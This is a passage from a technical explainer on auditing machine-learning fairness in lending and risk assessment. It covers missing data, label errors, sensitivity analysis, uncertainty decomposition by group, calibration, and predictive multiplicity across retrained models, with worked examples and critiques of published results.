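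This extreme result depends on the lender requiring exact equality and using the same rule for both groups. If it accepted a gap of 0.1, it could cut the error rate to 30%. If it could use group membership, it could meet equalised odds with a 20% error rate by reversing a fifth of group A's signals. That would make decisions worse for group A without improving them for group B. A more reliable signal for group B would make the reversals unnecessary.

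### Missing values

Most models need a value for every feature, so developers either drop incomplete records or fill in the gaps, often with the average. Both methods can cause problems if one group has more missing values. Suppose another 25 repayers in group B had no recorded income, so the lender left them out of the test. In use, the model would replace their missing incomes with the average and approve only 10 of them. The true positive rate for all repayers in group B would then be 90/125, or 0.72, and the lender would again report a real gap as zero.

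In *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, Guha, Khan and colleagues compared the quality of different groups' records in five common datasets. The share of missing values differed significantly between groups in 17 features, and the disadvantaged group had more missing values in 14 of them. But they found no such pattern for outliers, and their software flagged more suspected label errors in the privileged group in four out of six comparisons. So an auditor shouldn't assume that a disadvantaged group's data are worse in every respect.

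Comparing missing values by group takes little effort and doesn't require outcome data. The auditor should count missing values before anyone drops or fills in records, and should also calculate the fairness measure separately for people with complete and incomplete records. The comparison fails if staff enter a zero or a typical value when they don't know the real one. Some missing data also doesn't show up as an empty cell in a table, as with the truncated videos in D-Vlog, a dataset for detecting depression.

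Two groups can also have equal rates of missing values for different reasons. One group may leave out income because it is irregular, another for privacy. Sometimes a missing value is informative. In the census data, occupation is blank for people under 18 because the question doesn't apply to them. Guha and colleagues found that marking missing categories as "missing" improved fairness more often than filling them in, probably because the model could then learn what a blank meant.

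### Splitting a disparity into bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, propose a way to work out whether a gap in error rates comes from the model or from its data. Imagine training the same kind of model on many different samples. A group's average error then has three parts:

| Part | Where the error comes from | Remedy if it differs between groups |
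|---|---|---|
| Noise | Even the best possible predictor can't determine the outcome from these features | Record more informative features |
| Bias | The typical trained model differs from the best predictor, often because it is too simple | Use a more flexible kind of model |
| Variance | A model trained on one sample differs from the typical one | Collect more training examples |

"Bias" has its statistical meaning here, not prejudice. Noise in this sense is aleatoric uncertainty, and variance is a form of epistemic uncertainty. The gap between two groups' error rates is the absolute value of a sum:

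$$\text{gap} = |\Delta_{\text{noise}} + \Delta_{\text{bias}} + \Delta_{\text{variance}}|$$

where each $\Delta$ is the difference between the groups in that part. For yes-or-no decisions the parts need weights, because a random deviation from a wrong decision is an improvement.

Differences in noise and variance between groups can cancel. If group A has six percentage points more error from noise and group B has six more from variance, the gap between their error rates is zero. More training data for group B would lower its error rate and create a gap, even though the model would be no worse for group A.

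If the groups differ in noise, a model using the same features can equalise their errors only by adding bias or variance. Many fairness methods do this by making predictions worse for the group with the lower error rate. Chen and colleagues argue that this is hard to justify in medicine, and that developers should first check whether better data would help.

The variance is the easiest part to estimate, because the developer can retrain the model on bootstrap samples and see how much the predictions change. Another option is to train on samples of increasing size $n$ and fit a curve to each group's error:

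$$\text{error}(n) = \alpha n^{-\beta} + \delta$$

If the groups' curves approach each other as $n$ grows, more data should narrow the gap. The constant $\delta$ contains the noise and any remaining bias. It is often hard to estimate from samples of realistic size, and separating noise from bias is harder still. With many features, no method can separate them reliably without further assumptions. However, any two models that use the same features have the same noise, so it cancels out when developers compare the models.

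Chen and colleagues set aside the problem of historically biased labels, so their method treats the recorded outcomes as correct. For instance, it would not find the nine-point gap in the mislabelled lending example, which can be found only by checking the labels.

### Checking a sample of labels

The most direct check is to return to the original evidence, such as bank statements, for a sample of people. The choice of people greatly affects the chance of finding errors. In the mislabelled example, 20 of the 1,200 records are wrong. A random sample of 20 from the whole test set would contain no errors about 71% of the time. But 15 of the errors are among the 80 people in group B whom the model rejected and the lender recorded as defaulters. A random sample of 20 from those 80 would miss all the errors less than 1% of the time.

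The auditor must then check the matching people in group A. If the lender had mislabelled the same share of them, 75 out of 400, group A's true positive rate would also fall to about 0.70 and the gap would almost disappear. The auditor also needs to check the other combinations of decision and recorded outcome, since errors there can move the rates in the opposite direction. A small sample gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If 4 of the 20 labels were wrong, the 95% Wilson interval would run from about 8% to 42%, so it would be better to check all 80.

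Relabelling fails when reviewers share the prejudice or misunderstanding that caused the original errors, when the outcome is a proxy, or when the lender never observed the outcome.

Software can help choose which labels to check by finding records where a model's confident prediction differs from the label. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes an audit of this kind for models that outline objects in images. The audit looks for label errors concentrated in one subgroup. It needs no verified labels, but its results are only signs of possible bias, not estimates of the real error rate, and a small verified set gives more direct confirmation. If the model has learned a pattern of label errors as though it were correct, its predictions will match the wrong labels and the software may not flag them.

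It is risky to let software correct the data automatically. Guha and colleagues evaluated 26,400 models, comparing standard repairs with leaving the data largely as they were. Some repairs replaced missing values or outliers, and others flipped training labels that looked wrong. About two-thirds of the combinations they tested had no significant effect on fairness, but harm was more common than improvement:

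| Repair | Fairness worse | Fairness better | Accuracy better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 23.6% | 17.1% | 49.1% |
| Outliers | 19.6% | 8.2% | 28.0% |
| Suspected label errors | 33.3% | 23.8% | 90.5% |

The gap in true positive rates had the worst results, widening in 32.7% of cases and narrowing in 7.5%. The gap in the share of positive predictions that were correct narrowed slightly more often than it widened. In 38 of 40 situations, at least one technique did not make fairness worse, so it is worth measuring the effects of several before choosing one. But nobody had verified the outcomes in these datasets, so some of the apparent harm could come from judging better models against wrong test labels.

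### How much label error would overturn the verdict

If checking the labels is impossible or too expensive, the auditor can ask how many would have to be wrong to change the conclusion. Suppose the lender accepts a true positive gap of up to 0.1. Label errors lower group B's real rate fastest when people the model rejected were recorded as defaulters but actually repaid. With $k$ such errors the rate is $80/(100+k)$, which falls below 0.7 when $k$ reaches 15. The rate would rise above 0.9 if 12 of the rejected people recorded as repayers had actually defaulted. So the conclusion could change if as few as 1% of the 1,200 labels were wrong, provided the errors were all of this second kind. In group A it would take at least 56 errors to change the conclusion.

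Fawkes and colleagues developed a general method for this kind of sensitivity analysis. The auditor first draws a causal graph of how the recorded data might differ from the truth, then sets a limit on that difference, such as the largest share of outcomes that could be wrong. Software then finds the smallest and largest values of the fairness measure that are consistent with the data, the graph and the limit. Repeating this with different limits shows when the measure stops being informative.

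In a test on the Adult data, Fawkes and colleagues trained a model to satisfy equalised odds. If up to 5% of the outcomes were wrong and up to 5% of the population were missing from the data, the real gap could, in the worst case, be as large as the measure allows. Across the 14 datasets, demographic parity was the least sensitive to these problems. The most sensitive was predictive parity, which requires the share of positive decisions that are correct to be equal across groups. But demographic parity is robust largely because it ignores outcomes, which is also its main weakness.

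Worst-case limits can be too pessimistic, and they depend more on where the label errors are assumed to fall than on the error rate. In the lending example, 5% of all labels is 60 records. If every error were in group B, that group's real true positive rate could be as low as 0.50, making the gap 0.30. But if the lender had good reason to believe that at most 5% of the labels were wrong within each combination of group, decision and recorded outcome, the gap could not exceed 0.05.

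An unrealistic assumption can therefore give false reassurance. For the COMPAS data, an analyst could assume that the only errors in the reoffending records are undetected offences. The analyst could also assume that the chance of detection depends only on a person's race and whether they reoffended. This second assumption considerably narrows the possible range of some error rates and determines the false negative rate exactly, but it would be wrong if, say, police watched some neighbourhoods more closely than others. Fawkes and colleagues recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible and adding them one at a time to show which ones the conclusion depends on.

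## Measuring how uncertain a model is about each group

Even when the records are correct, an audit usually treats every prediction as equally reliable. In the earlier example, two applicants each have an average score of 0.6 across five models. One, Maria, gets 0.6 from every model. The other, Tom, gets 0.9, 0.3, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, so two of the five models would reject him at a threshold of 0.5.

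### Splitting the uncertainty in two

If an applicant repays with probability $p$, the variance of the outcome is $p(1-p)$. This is zero when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5. If $M$ models give the scores $p_1, \dots, p_M$, with an average of $\bar p$, then

$$\underbrace{\bar p(1-\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_m(1-p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} (p_m-\bar p)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

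The aleatoric part is each model's uncertainty about the outcome, averaged over the models. The epistemic part is the variance of the scores across models.

| | Maria | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | 0.24 | (0.09 + 0.21 + 0.09 + 0.21 + 0.24)/5 = 0.168 |
| Epistemic | 0 | (0.09 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0)/5 = 0.072 |
| Total | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The totals are equal because the average scores are equal. But 30% of Tom's uncertainty comes from disagreement between the models, which more data on people like him might reduce.

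Ensembles and Bayesian neural networks are two common ways to get several predictions for one person. An ensemble is a set of models trained separately, often on the same data but from different random starting points. A Bayesian neural network is a single network whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers, and it draws a new set of weights for each prediction. Both methods take extra computation, and neither works with a finished model that gives only one score per person.

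### Comparing groups by their uncertainty

Kuzucu and colleagues propose using these quantities as fairness measures. They average each kind of uncertainty over the members of each group and divide the minority group's average by the majority group's. A ratio of 1 means equal average uncertainty, and they call a model unfair if the ratio is below 0.8 or above 1.2. They apply the same range to ratios of approval rates, error rates and accuracy.

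In the lending example, the total uncertainty averages 0.20 in group A and 0.24 in group B, whose scores are all close to 0.5. The ratio is 1.2, which only just passes. Suppose the models disagree about everyone in group B as much as they do about Tom, while their scores for people in group A typically vary by only 0.02. The epistemic uncertainty is then 0.072 in group B and 0.0004 in group A, a ratio of 180, which the total uncertainty doesn't show. But the size of that ratio means little, because it would jump to 720 if group A's epistemic uncertainty fell to 0.0001, even if nothing changed for group B. The difference between the groups would be about 0.07 in both cases.

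The proposal also has an individual version, based on the principle that similar people should have similar uncertainties. If $U_i$ is person $i$'s uncertainty and $N(i)$ contains the $k$ people most similar to them, the person's score for consistency is

$$1 - \left|\, U_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N(i)} U_j \,\right|$$

If Tom's epistemic uncertainty is 0.072 and his nearest neighbours' averages 0.012, his consistency is 0.94. This measure also depends on scale. When everyone's uncertainty is tiny, everyone's consistency is close to 1, even if some people's uncertainty is many times larger than others'.

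Kuzucu and colleagues claim that neither equal uncertainty across groups nor fairness on point-based measures implies the other. Both claims are correct and easy to prove by hand. If every model gives everyone in one group 0.9 and everyone in the other 0.1, the groups' uncertainties are identical, but at a threshold of 0.5 the approval rates are 100% and 0%. If one group consists of people like Maria and the other of people like Tom, the approval rates are the same but the epistemic uncertainties differ. Kuzucu and colleagues instead proved the claims with counterexamples from Bayesian networks trained on three small synthetic datasets.

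| Ratio of minority to majority | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of positive decisions | 1.07 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| Equal opportunity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Equalised odds | 1.05 | 0.95 | 7.90 |
| Accuracy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Epistemic uncertainty | 1.01 | 2.75 | 1.05 |
| Aleatoric uncertainty | 4.68 | 0.87 | 1.04 |

In sets 1 and 2, the model passes all four point-based measures but fails on one kind of uncertainty. In set 3, it passes on both kinds of uncertainty, although its accuracy is 74% for the minority and 93% for the majority.

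The epistemic gap in set 2 is large only as a ratio. The groups are the same size, but the minority's features are much more spread out, so the network has less evidence about any particular kind of person in that group. Epistemic uncertainty still makes up only about 0.6% of the minority's total uncertainty and 0.2% of the majority's. The estimates come from ten draws of the network's weights, and the ratios have no error margins, a weakness they share with the point-based measures they are meant to supplement.

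### Results on real data

Kuzucu and colleagues then tested three real datasets. They used Bayesian networks to predict reoffending in the COMPAS data and high income in Adult. They trained an ensemble of five models on D-Vlog, a depression dataset of sound and image features from 961 YouTube videos. In the table, bold marks ratios outside their tolerance.

| Groups compared | Positive decisions | Equal opportunity | Equalised odds | Accuracy | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
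|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, Black/white | **2.84** | **2.19** | **1.57** | 1.03 | **1.55** | **1.46** |
| COMPAS, women/men | **0.31** | **0.54** | **0.40** | 1.13 | **0.50** | **0.78** |
| COMPAS, under 25/over 45 | **2.44** | **1.48** | **2.37** | 0.85 | **4.35** | **3.36** |
| Adult, Black/white | **0.75** | 1.08 | 0.87 | 1.12 | **151** | 1.00 |
| Adult, women/men | **0.62** | 1.04 | **0.79** | 1.18 | **521** | 1.00 |
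| D-Vlog sound, women/men | **0.75** | **0.73** | **1.40** | 0.84 | **1.38** | **1.32** |
| D-Vlog images, women/men | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.11 |
| D-Vlog both, women/men | 1.01 | 0.89 | **1.68** | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

None of these comparisons repeats the pattern from synthetic sets 1 and 2. Whenever an uncertainty measure indicates a problem, at least one point-based measure does too. Uncertainty might still help explain these disparities, and Kuzucu and colleagues present it partly for that purpose, but the published tables contradict some of their explanations.

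In COMPAS, epistemic uncertainty is higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, and higher for men than for women, although the dataset has more Black defendants and more men. Kuzucu and colleagues attribute this to an imbalance between people who reoffended and people who didn't, and suggest collecting more data. But the groups with higher uncertainty are the more balanced ones, since reoffenders make up 52% of Black defendants and 48% of men, compared with 39% of white defendants and 35% of women. Kuzucu and colleagues also suggest that the measure might reveal biased labels, but a network that has learned a consistent labelling error may reproduce it with low uncertainty.

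The ratios for Adult are huge because their denominators are close to zero. The epistemic uncertainty is listed as 0.0001 for Black people and 0.0000006 for white people. For men it is 0.00000006, and even allowing for rounding, the ratio of women to men should be at least 750, not 521. The text describes this as a bias against men, but in the table women have the higher uncertainty. The total uncertainties, between 0.0003 and 0.0008, are also smaller than the aleatoric uncertainty, which is listed as 0.01 for every group. This is impossible because the total is the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties. The Adult results therefore can't support a conclusion in either direction.

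The D-Vlog result has the most plausible explanation. The dataset's creators cut every video off at 596 seconds. Videos by depressed women were the longest, at 667 seconds on average, so they lost the most material. Using only sound, the model missed 43% of depressed women and 22% of depressed men, and both kinds of uncertainty were higher for women. Kuzucu and colleagues argue that the lost material made women's outcomes harder to predict, and that the point-based measures didn't capture this consistently, although three of the four flagged a gap. They didn't test the explanation by training on the full recordings. If it is right, the added uncertainty is irreducible only for someone who has just the shortened videos.

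When the model used sound and images together, its uncertainties for women and men were equal, but its accuracy was 59% for women and 73% for men. The uncertainty measures did not reveal this disparity, which a simple comparison of accuracy would have shown. The accuracy ratio of 0.81 passes only because the figure for women is in the numerator; the inverse ratio, 1.24, fails.

### High uncertainty or poor calibration

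A model's reported uncertainty can be wrong. In the lending example, group B's scores of 0.4 and 0.6 imply an uncertainty of 0.24, but the actual repayment rates of 20% and 80% give 0.16. For group A, the implied uncertainty is 0.20 and the actual uncertainty is 0.15. Group B's uncertainty is therefore 1.07 times group A's, not 1.2 times, and most of the apparent gap comes from poor calibration.

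The same check works for the published results. Kuzucu and colleagues appear to add the variances for both outcomes (repayment and default in the lending case), which doubles every value and raises the maximum from 0.25 to 0.5. Their highest published value is 0.49, which would be impossible if they used the variance of only one outcome. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025) also describes adding up the variances of all the classes.

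Let $q$ be the chance of error that a person's average score implies, so that a score of 0.6 or 0.4 gives $q = 0.4$. The total uncertainty on the doubled scale is $2q(1-q)$. If a group's average uncertainty is $U$, its average chance of error must lie in the range

$$\frac{1-\sqrt{1-2U}}{2} \;\le\; \bar q \;\le\; U$$

The lower limit applies if everyone in the group has the same chance of error, and the upper limit if each person's chance is either 0% or 50%. If the model is calibrated, the group's actual error rate should also fall in this range, apart from sampling error.

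| Group | Total uncertainty | Implied error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic set 1, minority | 0.493 | 44–49% | 5% |
| Synthetic set 1, majority | 0.105 | 6–11% | 5% |
| COMPAS, Black | 0.231 | 13–23% | 30% |
| COMPAS, white | 0.158 | 9–16% | 32% |
| COMPAS, under 25 | 0.347 | 22–35% | 36% |
| COMPAS, over 45 | 0.103 | 5–10% | 25% |
| D-Vlog both, women | 0.46 | 36–46% | 41% |
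| D-Vlog both, men | 0.46 | 36–46% | 27% |

In synthetic set 1, the model's average confidence in its decisions about the minority was at most 56%, but 95% of those decisions were correct. The test set had at most about 40 people from each group, so the true accuracy could be as low as 83%, which is still far above 56%. The minority's data contain no noise. Both features lie between 0 and 1 for people with one outcome and between −1 and 0 for people with the other, so the features determine the outcome.

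The scale of the features explains the low confidence. The network had no hidden layers, so it worked much like logistic regression, in which small feature values give scores close to 0.5. The majority's features are centred on 7 and −7. If the weight on each feature were 0.25, the uncertainty would be about 0.49 for the minority and 0.11 for the majority, almost exactly as published. (This calculation assumes a misprint in the published formulas, which put positive outcomes on opposite sides of zero in the two groups. A network this simple could not fit that pattern.) The aleatoric ratio of 4.68 therefore reflects miscalibration, not a difference in noise.

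If a calibrated model is equally accurate for two groups, its total uncertainty for one group can't be more than twice that for the other. If the error rate is $e$, total uncertainty on the doubled scale must be between $e$ and $2e(1-e)$. With 5% errors, that range is 0.05 to 0.095. A ratio above 2 at equal accuracy means that the model is miscalibrated for at least one group, or that the samples are too small. The limit doesn't apply to epistemic uncertainty alone.

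In the COMPAS results, by contrast, the model was overconfident about nearly every group, and more so about white defendants than Black defendants. A well-calibrated model with the same accuracy would have had a total uncertainty of at least 0.30 for both races, and the ratio could have been anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.3. The reported ratio of 1.46 partly reflects the model's overconfidence about white defendants. The model was also far too confident about people over 45, but only slightly overconfident, if at all, about people under 25. Kuzucu and colleagues note that their COMPAS model was poorly calibrated, but they don't apply this to their comparisons between groups.

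In D-Vlog, the implied error rate fits the women's results but is too high for the men. Chance could explain some of this, because the test set contained only a fraction of the 322 men. Before comparing groups by uncertainty, an auditor should check whether the stated confidence matches the accuracy within each group. A lender can calculate uncertainty for new applicants without waiting to see who repays, but this check requires known outcomes, which weakens that advantage.

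### Whether the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated

The formula's two parts always add up to the total uncertainty, but they may not match the uncertainty that more data could reduce and the uncertainty it couldn't. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that the standard methods assign part of the epistemic uncertainty to the wrong component and miss another part.

The aleatoric estimate can wrongly include systematic error. Suppose half of the people in a group repay 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, depending on a pattern in their incomes that a simple model can't represent. All five models predict a repayment probability of 0.5 for everyone. The aleatoric estimate is 0.25 and the epistemic estimate is zero, so the lender would conclude that only chance separates borrowers who repay from those who don't. A more flexible model could find the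 pattern and reduce the uncertainty to 0.09. The remaining 0.16 is the square of the models' error, $(0.9-0.5)^2$, which the formula counts as noise. Chen and colleagues' split of a disparity into bias, variance and noise counts this error as bias.

Jiménez and colleagues found the same effect in an ensemble of ten neural networks trained on synthetic data. In the region where the true curve was hardest to learn, the data had almost no noise, but the networks all made similar mistakes. The ensemble's estimates there were high for aleatoric uncertainty and low for epistemic, the reverse of the truth.

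The methods don't fully capture the effect of the training sample. An ensemble's members usually learn from the same records, so their disagreement reflects random starting points and the order of the data, not how the predictions would change if the records covered different people. Jiménez and colleagues measured both effects by training networks on 20 different samples and from ten starting points. Every method they tested, including ensembles trained on bootstrap samples, underestimated the resulting variance. They recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds and checking for systematic error separately.

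Panero and colleagues divide epistemic uncertainty into three parts, which come from estimating a given model, choosing which model to use, and having one sample instead of another. Five networks with the same design and training records therefore leave out the last two. If the training data happened to contain unrepresentative members of a small group, all five could agree on the wrong answer.

There is also evidence that the two estimates tend to measure the same thing. Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in a different paper also titled *Position*, discuss experiments in which aleatoric estimates detected inputs unlike the training data about as well as epistemic ones, although this should be a task for epistemic uncertainty. Epistemic estimates were also about as good as aleatoric ones at predicting where human annotators would disagree. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the two kinds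 of uncertainty can't be separated exactly. According to *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026), epistemic uncertainty can also vanish as networks grow, so a lender might seem to close an epistemic gap by switching to a larger network. When Kuzucu and colleagues varied the size of their COMPAS network, the uncertainties changed but the groups stayed in the same order.

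Results from Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) are somewhat more encouraging. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, they took the features from 13 real datasets and generated the outcomes from known processes, so they could calculate the correct uncertainties. They then tested 17 methods on how well they ranked cases from least to most uncertain. The rank correlations with the correct order, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty.

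They also found that the true uncertainties were correlated, at about 0.42 when they defined epistemic uncertainty as the spread of plausible answers. The estimates should therefore be somewhat correlated, and earlier studies had exaggerated the problem by treating all correlation as a fault. Estimates from ordinary neural network ensembles had a correlation of 0.36, slightly below the true level. With a broader definition that includes the model's systematic error, nearly all methods produced estimates that were too strongly correlated, which supports Jiménez and colleagues.

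These results don't validate group ratios, because a rank correlation measures only whether a method puts cases in the right order, while a ratio of 1.5 is meaningful only if the uncertainty estimates are also the right size. The experiments covered only predictions of quantities, not yes-or-no outcomes. Another test suggests that the methods can fail to detect some unfamiliar groups. Models trained on white wines identified red wines as unfamiliar mostly when the wines' chemical measurements were far from the training data. Among wines at similar distances from the training data, even the best method separated the two colours poorly, with an AUC of 0.67, and the methods that performed best overall did little better than chance. Likewise, a model's estimated epistemic uncertainty might not be high for a minority whose features look ordinary individually but occur in unusual combinations.

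Developers can also design a model to keep the estimates apart. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) uses separate parts of a network for the two kinds of uncertainty. One learns from the model's reducible errors and the other from persistent ambiguity in the labels. On five benchmarks, this greatly reduced the correlation between the estimates without making the predictions worse. But a low correlation doesn't prove that the estimates are accurate. Wizgall and colleagues found that the methods with the least excess correlation weren't necessarily closest to the truth. Training a network this way also requires some record of ambiguity, such as several annotators' opinions of the same case, but a lender sees only one outcome per loan.

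### Discrimination in the data and discrimination in the model

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, use the same two terms in a different sense. Their fairness Pareto frontier is a curve showing the highest accuracy any model could reach with the available features while keeping a fairness gap below each given limit. The frontier determines aleatoric discrimination, the part that comes from the data and that no model can avoid. Epistemic discrimination is the distance between an actual model and the frontier.

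In Van Rooyen's example, a signal is less reliable for group B. The best possible accuracy is 90% without a fairness requirement, and 80% if the lender requires equalised odds and can use group membership. This ten-percentage-point loss comes from the data. If the lender's own model satisfies equalised odds with 77% accuracy, the further three-point loss is epistemic discrimination, which a better training method could remove.

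Nobody can test every possible model, so Wang and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the frontier. Their algorithm looks for the best combination of error rates that satisfies the fairness limit, then checks whether any model could produce those rates from the available features. If not, it adds a constraint to exclude that combination and searches again. Any existing fairness method gives a lower bound, so the true frontier lies between the two bounds.

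On Adult, COMPAS, the German credit data and a set of American high school records, the best existing methods came very close to the upper bound. Wang and colleagues conclude that there is little to gain from developing further methods for such datasets. However, they trained and tested on the same full dataset to remove sampling error, so their results show how well the methods work when the whole population is known. They don't show how well the methods would work for a lender with 200 applicants from one group.

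They then deleted features at random from Adult and COMPAS and replaced each missing value with the most common one. Men in Adult and white defendants in COMPAS always lost 10% of their values, while women and Black defendants lost 10%, 50% or 70%. As the imbalance grew, the frontier fell and the fairness methods lost accuracy. Restoring the deleted values would have removed the extra discrimination, so "aleatoric" discrimination in this test was irreducible only for someone limited to the damaged records.

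The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same model. If outcomes are equally random in both groups, aleatoric uncertainty may be high for both without causing any discrimination. A model could also be close to the frontier on average even though its predictions for a small group change with every retraining. Kuzucu and colleagues object that the frontier requires a difficult optimisation and provides no information about individuals. However, the frontier measures how much accuracy is lost by making a model fairer, which an uncertainty ratio can't do.

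### Whether unequal uncertainty is unfair

Kuzucu and colleagues define a model as fair when its uncertainties are the same across groups. Ferrara describes a more cautious position, in which differences in uncertainty are signs of unfairness and high epistemic uncertainty about a subgroup suggests too little training data. *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* (2025) also builds uncertainty into a fairness measure, for language models.

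The moral argument is strongest for epistemic uncertainty. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, argue that people in a minority should not be penalised because a model is uncertain about them, particularly if past exclusion caused that uncertainty. If a bank has seldom served a group and treats its uncertainty about them as risk, it will keep rejecting them and never learn whether it was wrong. The bank helped to create this uncertainty and could reduce it, which is not true of someone's chance of losing a job.

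Equalizing aleatoric or total uncertainty across groups is a poor goal. Suppose 50% of one group and 10% of another will repay, and the lender knows nothing else about them. A calibrated model gives everyone their group's rate, so total uncertainty is 0.25 in the first group and 0.09 in the second, a ratio of 2.8. To equalize them, the lender would have to report false probabilities or find better features for the more uncertain group. As with equal score distributions, the easiest way to reach equality is often to discard information about the group that the model predicts well. Kuzucu and colleagues accept that forcing the estimates to match wouldn't necessarily change the real uncertainties.

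Whether uncertainty harms anyone also depends on how the lender uses it. At a threshold of 0.5, Tom gets the same loan as Maria. Averaging tends to pull the scores of people like Tom towards the middle, so they do worse at strict thresholds and better at lenient ones. Uncertainty would harm Tom more directly if the lender charged him a higher rate because the models disagreed, or sent only uncertain cases to a slow manual review. An auditor should find out whether uncertainty affects prices, delays or refusals before deciding how serious a gap is.

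The lender can also test whether a gap in epistemic uncertainty is due to a lack of data. It can train several models with half of group B's records and several more with all of them, keeping group A's records the same. If the models trained on all the records disagree less about group B, more data will probably help. If they disagree just as much, the lender should look for another cause. Kuzucu and colleagues recommend more data for several groups, but they did not run this test.

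## Testing whether decisions and uncertainty estimates survive retraining

Retraining a model can change who gets a loan without changing any of the group rates. Suppose the lender draws a new training sample from the same population and trains a second model. Both models approve 80 of group B's 100 repayers and 20 of its 100 non-repayers, so all the rates match. But the two models may reject entirely different repayers and approve entirely different non-repayers. The outcome for 80 of the 200 people in group B would then depend on which model the lender used, even though every gap between the groups would still be zero.

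Models with about the same accuracy can give the same person conflicting predictions, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Two models that each misclassify 20% of a group can disagree on at most 40% of it, which here is 80 people. To find the actual number, the auditor has to retrain the model and compare the decisions person by person.

### Counting the models' votes

Self-consistency, a measure from Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, is the probability that two models trained in the same way on different samples make the same decision about a person. If $k$ models produce $a$ votes for yes and $b$ votes for no, then

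$$\text{disagreement} = \frac{2ab}{k(k-1)} \qquad \text{self-consistency} = 1 - \frac{2ab}{k(k-1)}$$

In the earlier example, three of the five models approve Tom and two reject him, so the disagreement is 12/20, or 0.6, and his self-consistency is 0.4. All five approve Maria, so her self-consistency is 1. With many models, the lowest possible self-consistency is about 0.5, which occurs when they split evenly. It can be lower with only a few models because the formula never pairs a model with itself.

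Five models give a very rough estimate, which can only be 1, 0.6 or 0.4. An applicant whom 90% of all possible models would approve has a 59% chance of a unanimous vote from five. Cooper and colleagues typically train 101 models.

Self-consistency is related to epistemic uncertainty, but the two can differ a lot. An applicant whose scores range from 0.55 to 0.95 has high epistemic uncertainty but perfect self-consistency, because all the scores are above the approval threshold. Another whose scores range from 0.49 to 0.51 has almost no epistemic uncertainty, but the decision can change from one model to another. Self-consistency therefore depends on the threshold. Neither measure depends on the recorded outcomes, so the models can all give the same wrong answer.

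### How many decisions change

To measure self-consistency, Cooper and colleagues set aside a test set, drew 101 bootstrap samples from the remaining data, trained a model on each and compared the predictions. They repeated this for ten divisions of the data. With random forests (ensembles of decision trees) on the COMPAS data, about half of the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means that at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter of defendants, the models split almost evenly. The two racial groups had almost identical distributions of self-consistency. Predictions for the Adult data were much more stable, with self-consistency above 0.9 for most people, but less stable for men than for women.

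Even trivial changes in training can alter decisions. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, trained neural networks on seven datasets, changing only the random starting point or removing a single training record. They compared 24 networks at a time on the tabular datasets and ten at a time on the two image datasets. With different starting points, at least two networks disagreed on 57% of the people in the German credit data and on about 4–10% of the cases in the other datasets. Removing one record produced disagreement on 26% of the German credit cases.

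The reasons for a decision were even less stable. When Black and colleagues listed the five features that most influenced each German credit prediction, two networks with different starting points shared little more than one feature on average. A rejected applicant who asked what to improve could get a different answer each time the model was retrained.

A more recent study, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026), found less instability. It examined a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk of reoffending. The researchers used records of about 17,500 releases to build 78 simple scoring systems with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups. Two systems picked at random classified 91% of people the same way, and all 78 did so for nearly 70%. Most disagreements involved people close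 to the threshold, even though the systems weighted the same features quite differently.

The models could have agreed less than they did. Singh and Castillo proved a lower limit on the average self-consistency of any set of models, which for a large set with an average error rate $L$ is roughly $1 - 2L(1-L)$. Their basic scoring systems were wrong about 35% of people in the test data, and 78 models with that error rate could agree as little as 54% of the time if they made their mistakes about different people. They agreed more often than that because they mostly made the same mistakes.

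The results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies varied different things. The 78 systems came from different runs of a search on the same training records, so comparing them doesn't show how a different sample would have changed the results. The systems also had to follow the same rules, such as never letting an adverse feature lower a person's risk score. Singh and Castillo suggest that such restrictions may explain some of the agreement. Cooper and colleagues drew new samples and let the models differ freely.

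Retraining can also change fairness gaps. *Same Model, Different People* cites work by Ganesh and others that found that group measures varied substantially between training runs. Trying to close the gaps may also make individual decisions less stable, according to research by Long and others described in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026). For instance, the earlier repair of the lending example's score distributions involved a random choice among group B's tied applicants, which would give each of them a self-consistency of 0.5.

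### Declining to decide when the models disagree

One response is for the software to abstain when the models disagree too much and leave the decision to someone else. Black and colleagues propose a selective ensemble, which combines several trained models and tests whether the majority is larger than coin flips would plausibly produce. The ensemble returns the majority decision if the test is significant at the 5% level and abstains otherwise. For any one person, this guarantees at most a 5% chance of returning a decision that most of the possible models would not make.

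The abstention rule of Cooper and colleagues requires a minimum self-consistency instead, 0.75 in their experiments. The two rules are similar for small ensembles but become very different for large ones:

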